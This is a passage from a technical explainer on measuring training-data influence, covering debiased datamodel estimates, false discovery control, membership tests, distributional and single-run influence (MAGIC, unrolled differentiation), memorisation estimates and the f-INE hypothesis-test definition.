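$X$ has one row for each of the $m$ runs and one column for each picture, and $y$ holds the outputs. If a picture's coefficient is too low, runs that include it tend to have outputs above the prediction. Multiplying the prediction errors by $X^\top$ measures this pattern for every picture, and the matrix $M$ converts it into a change in the coefficients. $M$ should be close to the inverse of $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/m$, the matrix that describes how often pictures appear together.

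Smith (2026), in *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, reviews the method and derives its error:

$$\tilde\theta - \theta = \frac{1}{m}MX^{\top}\varepsilon + (M\hat\Sigma - I)(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The first term is noise, which determines the width of the interval. The second is leftover bias, and it has to be much smaller than the noise for the interval to be valid.

In most applications, such as studies of thousands of genes, researchers don't know how the variables are correlated and have to estimate $M$. Having to estimate it limits the method to problems in which very few variables matter. In *Statistical Inference and Large-scale Multiple Testing for High-dimensional Regression Models*, Cai, Guo and Xia (2023) explain that the number of nonzero coefficients, out of $d$, must be well below $\sqrt m/\log d$. If researchers know the correlations, they can get intervals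 of the same width with up to about $m/\log d$ nonzero coefficients. For 300,000 networks and 50,000 pictures, those limits are about 51 and 28,000, ignoring constants.

The engineer knows the correlations from having drawn the subsets. If each picture enters independently with probability $p$, the indicators are uncorrelated and each has variance $p(1-p)$. *Linear Regression from 1-bit Quantized Data* (2026) notes that the inverse of a known covariance matrix can serve as $M$. Once the engineer subtracts $p$ from every indicator, $M$ is the identity matrix divided by $p(1-p)$. *Fast Debiasing of the LASSO Estimator* (Banerjee, Saunderson and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar closed-form correction for any design with uncorrelated columns. This avoids a separate optimisation for each coefficient, which would mean 50,000 optimisations for CIFAR-10.

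### An interval that survives a wrong surrogate

For independent inclusion, the corrected coefficient of picture $j$ is

$$\tilde\theta_j = \hat\theta_j + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{x_{rj}-p}{p(1-p)}\,\big(y_r-\hat y_r\big),$$

where $\hat y_r$ is the datamodel's prediction for run $r$. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, published the general form of this estimator and list data attribution among its uses. The version for datamodels and the standard errors below are a derivation from such standard results, not a published datamodel experiment.

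The weight in the sum is $1/p$ for runs that include the picture and $-1/(1-p)$ for runs that don't. Averaging any quantity with these weights therefore gives its mean with the picture minus its mean without it. For the network's output, this difference is $\tau_j(p)$ on average, the picture's average marginal effect. For a linear prediction it is $\hat\theta_j$, because the other pictures are equally common in both groups. So

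$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\theta_j] = \hat\theta_j + \tau_j(p) - \hat\theta_j = \tau_j(p).$$

The fitted coefficient cancels, so the estimate is unbiased even if the lasso has shrunk the coefficient to zero or the network's output is far from linear in the indicators.

The cancellation works only if the runs used for the correction had no part in fitting the datamodel. One solution is cross-fitting, which fits a datamodel on half of the runs, corrects it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. A proof in *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026) uses a similar split, with the lasso fitted on one half of the data and corrected on the other. Without the split, the correction may be zero or close to it. An ordinary regression makes its errors uncorrelated with every indicator, and Witter and colleagues show that for Shapley values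 and a linear surrogate the correction is then exactly zero. With 10,000 runs and 50,000 coefficients, a lightly penalised datamodel can fit every output so closely that its errors on those runs and the width of the interval would both be almost zero.

Knowing the inclusion probability makes a large difference. Voltarelli and Oliveira (2026) prove in *Debiasing the Lasso under Weaker Tail Assumptions* that a debiased lasso can give valid intervals when the linear model is wrong and the covariance is unknown. But when the indicators are uncorrelated, their theory requires the average squared error of the linear approximation to shrink roughly as $1/m$. If a datamodel leaves out real interactions, that error does not shrink, however many networks the engineer trains.

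The surrogate can also be nonlinear. Witter and colleagues also use decision trees, replacing $\hat\theta_j$ with the trees' average effect. With enough samples, this reduced the error of Shapley estimates by a factor of up to 3.4 compared with the previous best method.

No matter how good the surrogate is, the interval is for $\tau_j(p)$, which can still be far from leave-one-out influence. The published CIFAR-10 runs all use subsets of the same size, so intervals from them would only show a picture's effect relative to other pictures' effects.

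### How much the surrogate narrows the interval

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the output and $R^2$ the share of its variance that the datamodel explains in runs it wasn't fitted to. The prediction errors then have standard deviation $s\sqrt{1-R^2}$. Since one picture usually has little effect on their spread, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\tilde\theta_j) \approx \frac{s\sqrt{1-R^2}}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}},$$

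which is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard error of a difference in means. With cross-fitting, $m$ can be the total number of runs, because each run contributes to a correction once.

Suppose the lasso gives the murky picture a coefficient of zero. The engineer has 10,000 runs for the correction, each including the picture with probability 0.5. The margin has a standard deviation of 1, and the datamodel explains 19% of its variance. On average, the margin is 0.02 below the prediction when the picture is in the subset and 0.02 above it when it isn't. The corrected coefficient is $0 - 0.02 - 0.02 = -0.04$. Its standard error is $0.9/\sqrt{2{,}500} = 0.018$, compared with 0.020 for a difference in means. The 95% interval runs from −0.075 to −0.005, with a p-value of about 0.026, so there is some evidence of harm despite the lasso's coefficient of zero.

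| $R^2$ on new runs | Standard error, relative to a difference in means | Runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.23 | 0.88 | 77% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.84 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1% |

Training noise limits how much a surrogate can narrow the intervals, because no surrogate can predict the effect of the seed from the list of training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Vary and colleagues, the choice of subset typically accounted for about 23% of the variance, so even a perfect surrogate would narrow the intervals by only 12%. The lasso of Ilyas and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.32 with the outputs, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of roughly 0.10. It would narrow the intervals by 5%, which is hardly worth the effort for someone who only wants intervals. A surrogate could help more in the two language tasks that Vary and colleagues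 tested, where the subset accounted for about 84% and 72% of the variance. A perfect surrogate would reduce the standard errors there to 0.40 and 0.53 of their original size.

Even without a surrogate, the engineer should subtract the average output before applying the weights. If the margin averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1, weighting the raw margins gives a standard error about six times too large, because the variance then depends on the margin's size as well as its spread.

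### Choosing which pictures to test

If the engineer reports the largest of the 50,000 corrected coefficients, the estimate will be too high, as in Feldman and Zhang's search for influential pairs. Cross-fitting doesn't prevent this, because every run contributes to the final ranking. The engineer needs separate runs to test the chosen pictures.

Using the same runs for many queries correlates the errors for similar queries. Suppose the engineer estimates the murky picture's effect on 100 photographs of dogs and averages the results. If the errors were independent, the average would have a tenth of the standard error of a single estimate. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error falls only to 0.55 of its original size. The engineer can account for this correlation by first averaging the 100 margins within each run and treating that average as a single output.

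For long lists of tests, the Bonferroni correction is often too strict, and the usual alternative is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level $q$:

1. Sort the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $qk/N$.
3. Report the findings at ranks 1 to $k$.

Suppose the engineer tests ten pictures with $q = 0.05$, and the four largest p-values are above 0.1. The other six are:

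| Rank $k$ | p-value | Threshold $0.005k$ | At or below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |

The largest rank that passes is 5, so the engineer reports five pictures, including the one at rank 3. With Bonferroni, she would report two. The 5% limit applies to the list as a whole, not to each picture on it, and the picture at rank 5 is much less certain than the one at rank 1.

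With 50,000 pictures and one query, controlling the false discovery rate gives a moderate gain over Bonferroni. If 100 pictures pass at $q=0.1$, the p-value threshold is 0.0002, or about 3.7 standard errors, while Bonferroni at the 0.05 level requires 4.9. With 300,000 runs and prediction errors of 0.9, 3.7 standard errors corresponds to an effect of 0.012 on the margin.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. The estimates for different pictures on one query are nearly uncorrelated, because the pictures enter the subsets independently. Estimates for different queries share training runs, which makes their dependence harder to describe. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version allows any dependence but divides every threshold by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N$. This divisor is 2.9 for the ten pictures above, only one of which would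 still be significant, and about 21 for the 500 million training-test pairs in CIFAR-10.

Mehrabi and Rossi used the stricter version. For three findings among 2,000 tests at $q=0.2$, the threshold is about $3.7\times10^{-5}$, so their printed p-values of $5\times10^{-5}$ don't pass. But their formula is conservative, and an exact calculation for the same $U$ gives a p-value of about $4\times10^{-6}$, which passes, although the concern about the shared dog remains.

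In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) control false discoveries without computing a p-value for each coefficient. They train models on random subsets and estimate average marginal effects with a lasso. To find corrupted data, they use knockoffs, which add a decoy column to the regression for each training example. The decoy has the same distribution as the example's inclusion indicator but had no effect on training. If examples are included independently, each decoy can be a fresh random draw with the same inclusion probability. The number of decoys with large coefficients gives a rough estimate of how many real examples with large coefficients are false positives. The method produces a list of possibly corrupted examples but doesn't give a confidence interval for the size of each effect.

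### Influence is different from membership

Methods that identify training data use similar statistics for a different purpose, to test whether a model was trained on a given text. This matters in copyright cases. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests each text in a collection against the null hypothesis that the model never trained on it.

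They start with a detection score such as perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. They compare each candidate with $n$ texts that the model is known not to have seen:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen texts that score as low or lower}}{n+1}.$$

If 4 of 999 unseen texts score at least as low as the candidate, the candidate's p-value is $5/1000 = 0.005$. The method then multiplies each p-value by the estimated share of candidates that were not in the training set and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This multiplication raises power, because the ordinary procedure is too conservative when many null hypotheses are false.

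WikiMIA is a benchmark for detecting training data. In a test on it with the language model Pythia-1.4B, the target was for at most 5% of the texts identified as training data to be false positives. The average was 4.9%, compared with 13.1% for an earlier detector based on knockoffs. But strict targets leave little power to detect training texts. For the larger model GPT-NeoX-20B, the best detection score found about 6% of the training texts at a target of 10%, and 54% at a target of 30%.

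The guarantee applies to large collections, and only if the known unseen texts resemble the candidates that the model didn't train on. Liu and colleagues suggest using texts written after the model's training data ended. Such texts may mention new people and events, which makes them harder to predict than older unseen texts, so the older texts could look like training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a large mismatch can invalidate the guarantee.

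A membership test involves no query other than the text itself, so a small p-value isn't evidence that the text influenced any particular answer. Lin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on data that included poisoned images, planted to cause a specific wrong prediction. Removing up to half of the training data at random had no effect on that prediction. Every poisoned image was in the full training set, yet its leave-one-out influence on that prediction was close to zero.

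Membership tests can't find every training text either. They can detect a text only if training on it changed the model's score for that text. If the score didn't change, the text will look like one that wasn't in the training data, so a large p-value is not evidence that the text was absent.

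## Average influence over many training runs and influence within one run

The confidence intervals for differences in means and datamodel coefficients describe averages over many training runs. An average can miss the effect of an example that mainly changes how much the runs differ. It can also be a poor guide to the example's effect on the one model an engineer has deployed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the whole distribution of outputs with and without an example. Other researchers fix the seed and ask what the example did in one run.

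### Influence on the whole distribution

Let $P_D$ be the distribution of the query's output over training runs on dataset $D$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the distributional influence of example $z$ as

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(P_D,\; P_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of how two distributions differ. If $\Delta$ is the difference in means, this is ordinary leave-one-out influence. They also use the increase in variance and the Wasserstein distance. To calculate the Wasserstein distance between two equally large groups of runs, the engineer sorts the outputs in each group, pairs them by rank, and takes the root mean square of the differences.

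Suppose the classifier's margin on the dog photograph follows a bell curve with a mean of 1, whether or not the murky picture is in the training set. The standard deviation is 2 with the picture and 0.5 without it. The picture has no influence on the mean, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.5. The share of runs that misclassify the photograph is 31% with the picture and only 2% without it. The engineer could also have found this effect by comparing average accuracy on the photograph instead of the average margin. A mean influence of zero rules out an average effect only on the output the engineer measured.

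Such examples exist in real data. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to pick images whose removal should change an output's variance a lot but its mean only a little. Retraining confirmed the prediction.

They also removed a random 10% of the training data 20 times, trained 50 networks after each removal, and ranked the removals by change in mean and by change in variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on a dataset of concrete strengths and 11% on MNIST. Two random rankings would overlap by 10%. Part of this disagreement is probably noise, because a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20% of its value.

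The Wasserstein distance is never negative, so noise always pushes the estimate up. Even two groups of 50 runs on identical data would typically be about 0.3 standard deviations apart if the outputs follow a bell curve. The engineer should therefore compare the measured distance with distances between groups of runs on the same data, not with zero.

### Influence functions without convexity

Retraining 50 times for every removal takes a lot of compute, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues also predict the new distribution from models trained on the full data. For each seed, they estimate how removing the example would have changed the trained model. They use the adjusted models as an approximate sample of retrained models.

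The most direct way to estimate the shift is *unrolled differentiation*, which follows a derivative through every training step. Let $r_t$ be the estimated change in the parameters at step $t$ from removing $z$. For plain stochastic gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$ and $B$ examples per batch,

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla \ell_z(\theta_t).$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the batch, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. Each time $z$ appears, the last term adds the update that the model would have missed without $z$. The first term shrinks the existing difference in directions where the loss is curved, because later training corrects it.

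A batch of $B$ examples drawn from $n$ training examples contains $z$ with probability $B/n$, so the average push per step is $\eta_t\nabla\ell_z/n$. Near a minimum, the push and the shrinkage balance when $Hr = \nabla\ell_z/n$. Solving for $r$ gives $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z/n$, the parameter shift in the influence-function formula.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this argument that doesn't require a convex loss or a single minimum. It does need other assumptions:

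- The Hessian and the gradient of the loss on $z$ are bounded and change smoothly.
- The learning rates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The parameters and $r_t$ stay bounded, and training converges to a local minimum, not a saddle point.
- The gradient of the loss on $z$ doesn't point along directions in which the training loss is flat.
- At the minima, the curvature in every direction is either zero or above some fixed positive value.
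- Near the minima, noise-free gradient descent converges fast enough for the distance to the minimum to have a finite sum over time.

Under these assumptions, $r_t$ converges to the influence-function shift, calculated with an inverse that ignores flat directions, plus an undetermined component along those directions. The undetermined part doesn't matter if the query's output is insensitive to it. In the paper's experiments, the query's gradient had only a tiny component in flat directions.

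The requirement that training converge is harder to meet in practice. Suppose the curvature in one direction is a constant $h$ and the gradient of $z$ is also constant. Once the learning rates of the steps taken add up to $s$, the unrolled shift is a fraction $1-e^{-hs}$ of the influence-function shift, which is 95% when $hs=3$ but 10% when $hs=0.1$. Influence functions therefore overstate the shift in directions where training has barely started to converge. On the concrete data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and it was higher for smaller learning rates.

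A second argument in the paper assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which models with lower loss are exponentially more likely. In the limit where only the lowest-loss models remain, shifting each model by its influence function is the best small adjustment for turning the distribution before an example's weight changes into the distribution after. Both arguments concern small changes in weight, so neither guarantees that influence functions are accurate for removing an example completely.

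Across the random removals, no method except unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well, so predicting them was harder than the MNIST demonstration suggests.

### Leave-one-out effects need hundreds of seeds

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that weak correlations with leave-one-out retraining often reflect noise in the retrained models rather than failures of the attribution method. To test this, they removed single examples from the concrete dataset, retrained a small network many times, and compared its output on one query with the predictions of unrolled differentiation. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but for averages over runs it approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. The retrained models used different seeds from the full-data models, so matching seeds can't explain the agreement.

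Noise limits these correlations, as in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. If the variance of the true effects is 1% of the variance of the training noise, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only 0.10 with single retrained runs, but 0.71 with averages of 100 runs and 0.89 with averages of 400.

The experiment covers one small network and one query, and it tests unrolled differentiation, not influence functions. It also doesn't explain every earlier failure, because training noise can't have caused the poor correlations that Basu and colleagues found on the Iris data.

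### Asking about one run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, argue that people often want to explain an individual model, not the average model that a training procedure would produce. They split the error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts, where $f_\xi$ is the output after retraining with seed $\xi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(\hat f - f_\xi)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}_\xi[f_\xi]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\xi(f_\xi).$$

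A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. The second comes from the seed, so it remains even if the method predicts the average perfectly. If the engineer keeps the same starting parameters and batch order, the retrained output depends only on the data, so the second part disappears.

The influence of $z$ in one run is then the difference in loss for that seed alone, and its average over seeds is the usual leave-one-out influence. The two can differ greatly. Suppose removing the murky picture changes the query's loss by −0.9 in the deployed classifier's run and by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in three other runs. The average over the four runs is zero, even though the picture made the deployed classifier much worse on this query.

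The engineer needs only one more training run to measure the −0.9, with the same seed and the picture's weight set to zero. If the software reproduces runs exactly, the result has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence interval. An interval becomes useful when the engineer treats several seeds as a sample and estimates the average effect, for which a paired t-test is suitable.

### When an example appears

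Influence within one run can also depend on when the model saw the example. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study *trajectory-specific leave-one-out*, the change in the query's loss from dropping an example at one training step and leaving all other batches unchanged. Satoshi Hara and colleagues had introduced the quantity in 2019. For an example dropped at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, it is approximately

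$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q;\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla L(z;\theta_s).$$

The gradient on the right is the push that $z$ gave the model when it appeared. The product shows how much of that push remains after later training. If each later step removes 1% of what is left, 37% remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Two identical pictures that appear at different steps can therefore have very different effects in the same run, whereas an influence function computed on the final model gives them equal scores.

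Wang and colleagues store a compressed vector for each training example that summarises how the example changed the model's parameters and how later training steps altered that change. Multiplying this vector by the query's gradient gives the example's score. They checked the scores by retraining a small network on MNIST with the batch order unchanged. The scores had a high rank correlation with the true effects of removing an image, whether from the last epoch only or from every epoch. The influence function's scores had a very weak correlation.

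They then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Texts from the very start of training had a large influence on the final model. Influence fell sharply for texts seen after that, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose gradually for texts seen towards the end. Wang and colleagues explain the low stretch by saying that the model learned similar things from later texts, which made the earlier ones redundant.

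They tested this pattern with a procedure that picks training batches whose gradients resemble those of a validation batch. Using the procedure only for the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave nearly the same performance as using it throughout, with less than a fifth of the compute for selection. The test supports the broad pattern but not the scores of individual texts, which they didn't check by retraining the language model. Their formula also assumes plain gradient descent, an assumption known to cause errors for models trained with Adam or AdamW.

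### Differentiating through a whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes influence within a run without most of these approximations. It calculates the exact derivative of the query's output with respect to each training example's weight, called a *metagradient*. The predicted change in the output from removing a group of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives.

MAGIC works backwards from the end of training, starting with the sensitivity of the query's output to the final parameters. At each earlier step, it reloads or recomputes the model's state and calculates how much each example in the batch contributed to the output. It then converts the sensitivity to the later state into a sensitivity to the earlier one. Storing every state would take too much memory, so MAGIC keeps only a few and recomputes the others. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026)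 reports that for a run of $T$ steps, the number of stored states grows as $\log T$ and the computation as $T\log T$.

One backward pass scores all training examples, but for only one query. *Distributional* methods that carry the derivative forwards, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do, need a separate calculation for each removed example but can then handle any query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* arranges the metagradients in a matrix with one row per query. Recovering the full matrix would give predictions for all queries and all removals.

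The derivative is useful only if training responds smoothly to the weights. Adam can fail this condition because it divides by the square root of a running average that can be close to zero, where the square root's slope has no upper limit. Adding a small constant under the root limits the slope but changes how the model trains. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a constant of $10^{-6}$ worked, while $10^{-4}$ stopped an 86-million-parameter model from learning arithmetic.

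Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also the right magnitude, whereas the other methods' predictions needed rescaling.

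The remaining error comes from assuming that the effect of removing data is linear. It doesn't shrink with more seeds, because the seed is fixed. It grows with the share of data removed, so results for 1% subsets are a poor guide to removing half of the data. The engineer can estimate the error's usual size by retraining on random subsets with the same seed and comparing the predicted results with the actual ones.

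### Accurate scores that don't transfer to other runs

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models that were learning arithmetic from scratch. Half the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four families: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions, and code. The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order the models had not seen in training.

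MAGIC failed over a full training run of 30,518 steps. The derivative it carries backwards through training grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, until 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the derivative's size removed the overflow, but in tests on two seeds, the scores' correlations with retraining were only 0.217 and 0.168. Each test used just 12 subsets, so a 95% interval around 0.217 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. The data rule out accuracy close to what MAGIC achieved on CIFAR-10, but they don't show that the scores are worthless.

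MAGIC was accurate over short stretches of training. For a 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues attributed four separate 100-step windows and retrained each window 48 times without a random 1% of its text blocks. The median correlation was 0.86 in the window where the skill first appeared and 0.99 in the other three. Accuracy depended on the training setup. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400.

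The rankings did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks with a different batch size, optimiser or damping constant, the rank correlation between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Across seeds, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. The top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as random selections would, so using one run's ranking to choose blocks for the next would be about as effective as choosing at random.

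Averaging over runs could still reveal a stable ranking, but only if the true correlation between single runs is above zero. If it is 0.04, average scores over 100 runs would have a correlation of about 0.8 with averages over another 100. These blocks may also be an unusually hard case, because arithmetic exercises of the same kind are nearly interchangeable. Feldman and Zhang studied near-duplicates and rare images, where a particular training example has a clearer reason to matter, and found that most of their influential pairs reappeared in a second set of models.

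If effects in different runs had a correlation of 0.06, even a perfect estimate of average influence would have a correlation of only about 0.25 with the effects in one run. The existing methods' score of 0.25 in the CIFAR-10 comparison is therefore not evidence that they estimate average influence badly.

### Patterns across families of data

Although the rankings of blocks changed from run to run, Lee and colleagues found consistent patterns across families. They compared each family's share of the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks with its share of the window, so a ratio of 1 is what chance would give. They also trained the model from the point where the skill first appeared, with 3,200 of 25,600 blocks removed and three seeds for each type of removal:

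| Removed blocks | Ratio, most helpful 5% | Ratio, most harmful 5% | Problems solved out of 200 | p-value against random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 | below 0.0001 |
| Isolated facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 | 0.015 |
| Code | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 | 0.076 |
| Verbal descriptions | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 | 0.318 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 | 0.017 |
| Random blocks | | | 148 | |

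Worked examples and isolated facts are overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A high ratio therefore means that individual blocks in a family have large effects in either direction. Only the removal experiment measures how much the family helps overall. The two measures rank the four arithmetic families in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

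Only the result for worked examples passes a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons. Even that result is ambiguous, because worked examples share the format of the test problems, and the model may have needed them to learn how to answer. Part of each difference from random removal may also come from the total amount of arithmetic, since removing an arithmetic family leaves 42.9% arithmetic in the data, compared with 50% after random removal and 57.1% after removing web text. All 18 runs continue from one parent model, so the p-values reflect variation after that point and not between models trained from scratch.

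### When there is only one run

Nobody retrains the largest language models hundreds of times to measure influence. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses a single run to estimate one kind of influence, which is how much training on a text improves the model's ability to predict that same text. The method works because the training data is shuffled, so at any moment the model has trained on some texts and not others.

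They measure performance by the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the text a higher probability. Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of the texts in the batch that the model trained on at step $g$. Let $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ be the average for validation texts, which the model never trains on. The estimate is a *difference in differences*:

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

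The first bracket is the batch's improvement since just before the model trained on it. The second is the validation texts' improvement over the same period, which stands in for how much the batch would have improved if the model had not trained on it.

Suppose the average log-likelihood per token rises from −3.10 to −3.00 for the batch and from −3.00 to −2.95 for the validation texts. The estimated memorisation is $0.10 - 0.05 = 0.05$. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give −0.05, as if training had made the model worse at predicting the batch. Removing duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data can cause this, because it leaves the training texts harder to predict on average.

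The estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. *Parallel trends* means that the batch's texts would have improved as much on average as the validation texts if the model hadn't trained on the batch. *No anticipation* means that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. Parallel trends can fail if copies of the batch's texts appear later in training, because the batch then improves for a reason that doesn't apply to the validation texts. The engineer can check whether the two groups improved in parallel before step $g$, but this doesn't prove that they would have continued to.

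We can compute a confidence interval from the spread of the individual improvements. If they have standard deviations $s_g$ and $s_v$ over $n_g$ batch texts and $n_v$ validation texts, the standard error is $\sqrt{s_g^2/n_g + s_v^2/n_v}$. With 500 texts in each group and standard deviations of 0.1, the standard error is 0.0063, and the 95% interval for the example runs from about 0.038 to 0.062. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of texts but not from the choice of seed. All texts in the batch share one training step, so we can't learn from more texts whether the same batch would have the same effect in another run.

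Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models. Larger models memorised more and for longer. Memorisation also depended on the learning rate and on a batch's position in the training order. These patterns were stable across model sizes, so memorisation in larger models could be predicted from smaller ones. The learning rate often changes over the course of a single run, so its effect is hard to separate from that of training order.

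The method gives an average for a batch of texts rather than a figure for each one. It also measures only how training on a text affects the model's predictions of that same text, so it can't identify which training data led to the model's answer to a different question.

### Choosing a target for a decision

| Decision | Quantity to estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Explain an error of a deployed model | Effect in that run, with the seed fixed | Approximation error |
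| Decide whether to keep a picture for the next training run | Average effect over seeds | Training noise |
| Make retraining more repeatable | Change in the variance over seeds | Training noise |
| Choose types of data for a new model | Average effect of removing each type | Training noise and interactions between types |
| Measure memorisation in one large model | Difference in differences for a batch | Choice of texts and parallel trends |

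Removing the cause of a past error may not prevent that error in later versions of a model. If the murky picture caused the deployed classifier's mistake, retraining without it under the same seed will remove the mistake. But the next version will probably use new data and a new batch order, in which case only the picture's average effect over training runs is relevant. The engineer should therefore test the removal over several seeds before relying on it.

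A company could reasonably base payments to data owners on either quantity. Influence within one run describes what an owner's data contributed to the model the company sells. But it can depend on when the data appeared in training, so two owners who supplied identical texts could receive different amounts. Averaging over random orders removes this dependence on timing but requires many more training runs.

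## f-INE: influence defined as the outcome of a hypothesis test

If the murky dog-and-fish picture changed the classifier a lot, someone who sees only the classifier's output on the query should be able to tell whether the picture was in the training set. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiva and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a definition of influence. Like Mlodozeniec and colleagues, they compare whole distributions of outputs over training runs, but they measure the difference by how well a statistical test can tell the distributions apart. They also propose an algorithm that estimates this influence from a single training run.

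### The trade-off curve

Let $P$ be the distribution of the output when the model trains on the full dataset, and $Q$ the distribution when it trains without a subset $S$, which can be a single picture. The null hypothesis is that the training data included $S$. A test rejects or fails to reject the null based on one output.

The test can make two kinds of error. A type I error is a false alarm, in which the test declares $S$ missing although the model trained on it. A type II error is a miss, in which $S$ was missing and the test fails to notice. Their probabilities are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A stricter test lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$, and the trade-off curve gives the lowest possible $\beta$ for each $\alpha$:

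$$T(P,Q)(\alpha) = \inf\{\beta_\phi : \alpha_\phi \le \alpha\},$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all tests. If $S$ has no influence, $P$ and $Q$ are identical and no test can beat guessing, so the curve is the straight line $\beta = 1-\alpha$. The further the curve lies below this line, the more influence $S$ has. Panda and colleagues call this curve the *f-influence* of $S$.

The idea comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) measures that change with trade-off curves. A privacy guarantee has to hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, whereas f-influence concerns one dataset, subset and query. Privacy auditors test such guarantees by planting examples, called canaries, in some training sets and trying to detect them. Influence functions can also help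 with auditing, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses them to choose good canaries.

### Why there is no single ranking

Panda and colleagues compare two harmful training examples. Removing $d_1$ always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing $d_2$ raises it by 1 point, but only in 10% of training runs, so the average gain is 0.1 points for both. An engineer who plans to retrain once should remove $d_1$, because removing $d_2$ will probably do nothing. If she plans to train 20 models and keep the best one, she should remove $d_2$, because there is an 88% chance that at least one model gains the full point.

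The trade-off curves show the same ambiguity. Suppose training noise also moves accuracy up and down along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The lowest possible miss rates are then:

| False alarm rate $\alpha$ | Miss rate for $d_1$ | Miss rate for $d_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 89% |
| 5% | 87% | 86% |
| 20% | 63% | 72% |
| 50% | 31% | 45% |

When false alarms have to be rare, $d_2$ is easier to detect because its occasional large effect stands out from the noise, but $d_1$ is easier to detect when the test allows more false alarms. The curves cross, so neither example is more influential at every false alarm rate.

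### The Gaussian score

Curves that cross can't be put in order, so Panda and colleagues restrict themselves to a family of curves that never cross. These are the curves for telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by $\mu$. Any point on such a curve gives the same value of

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

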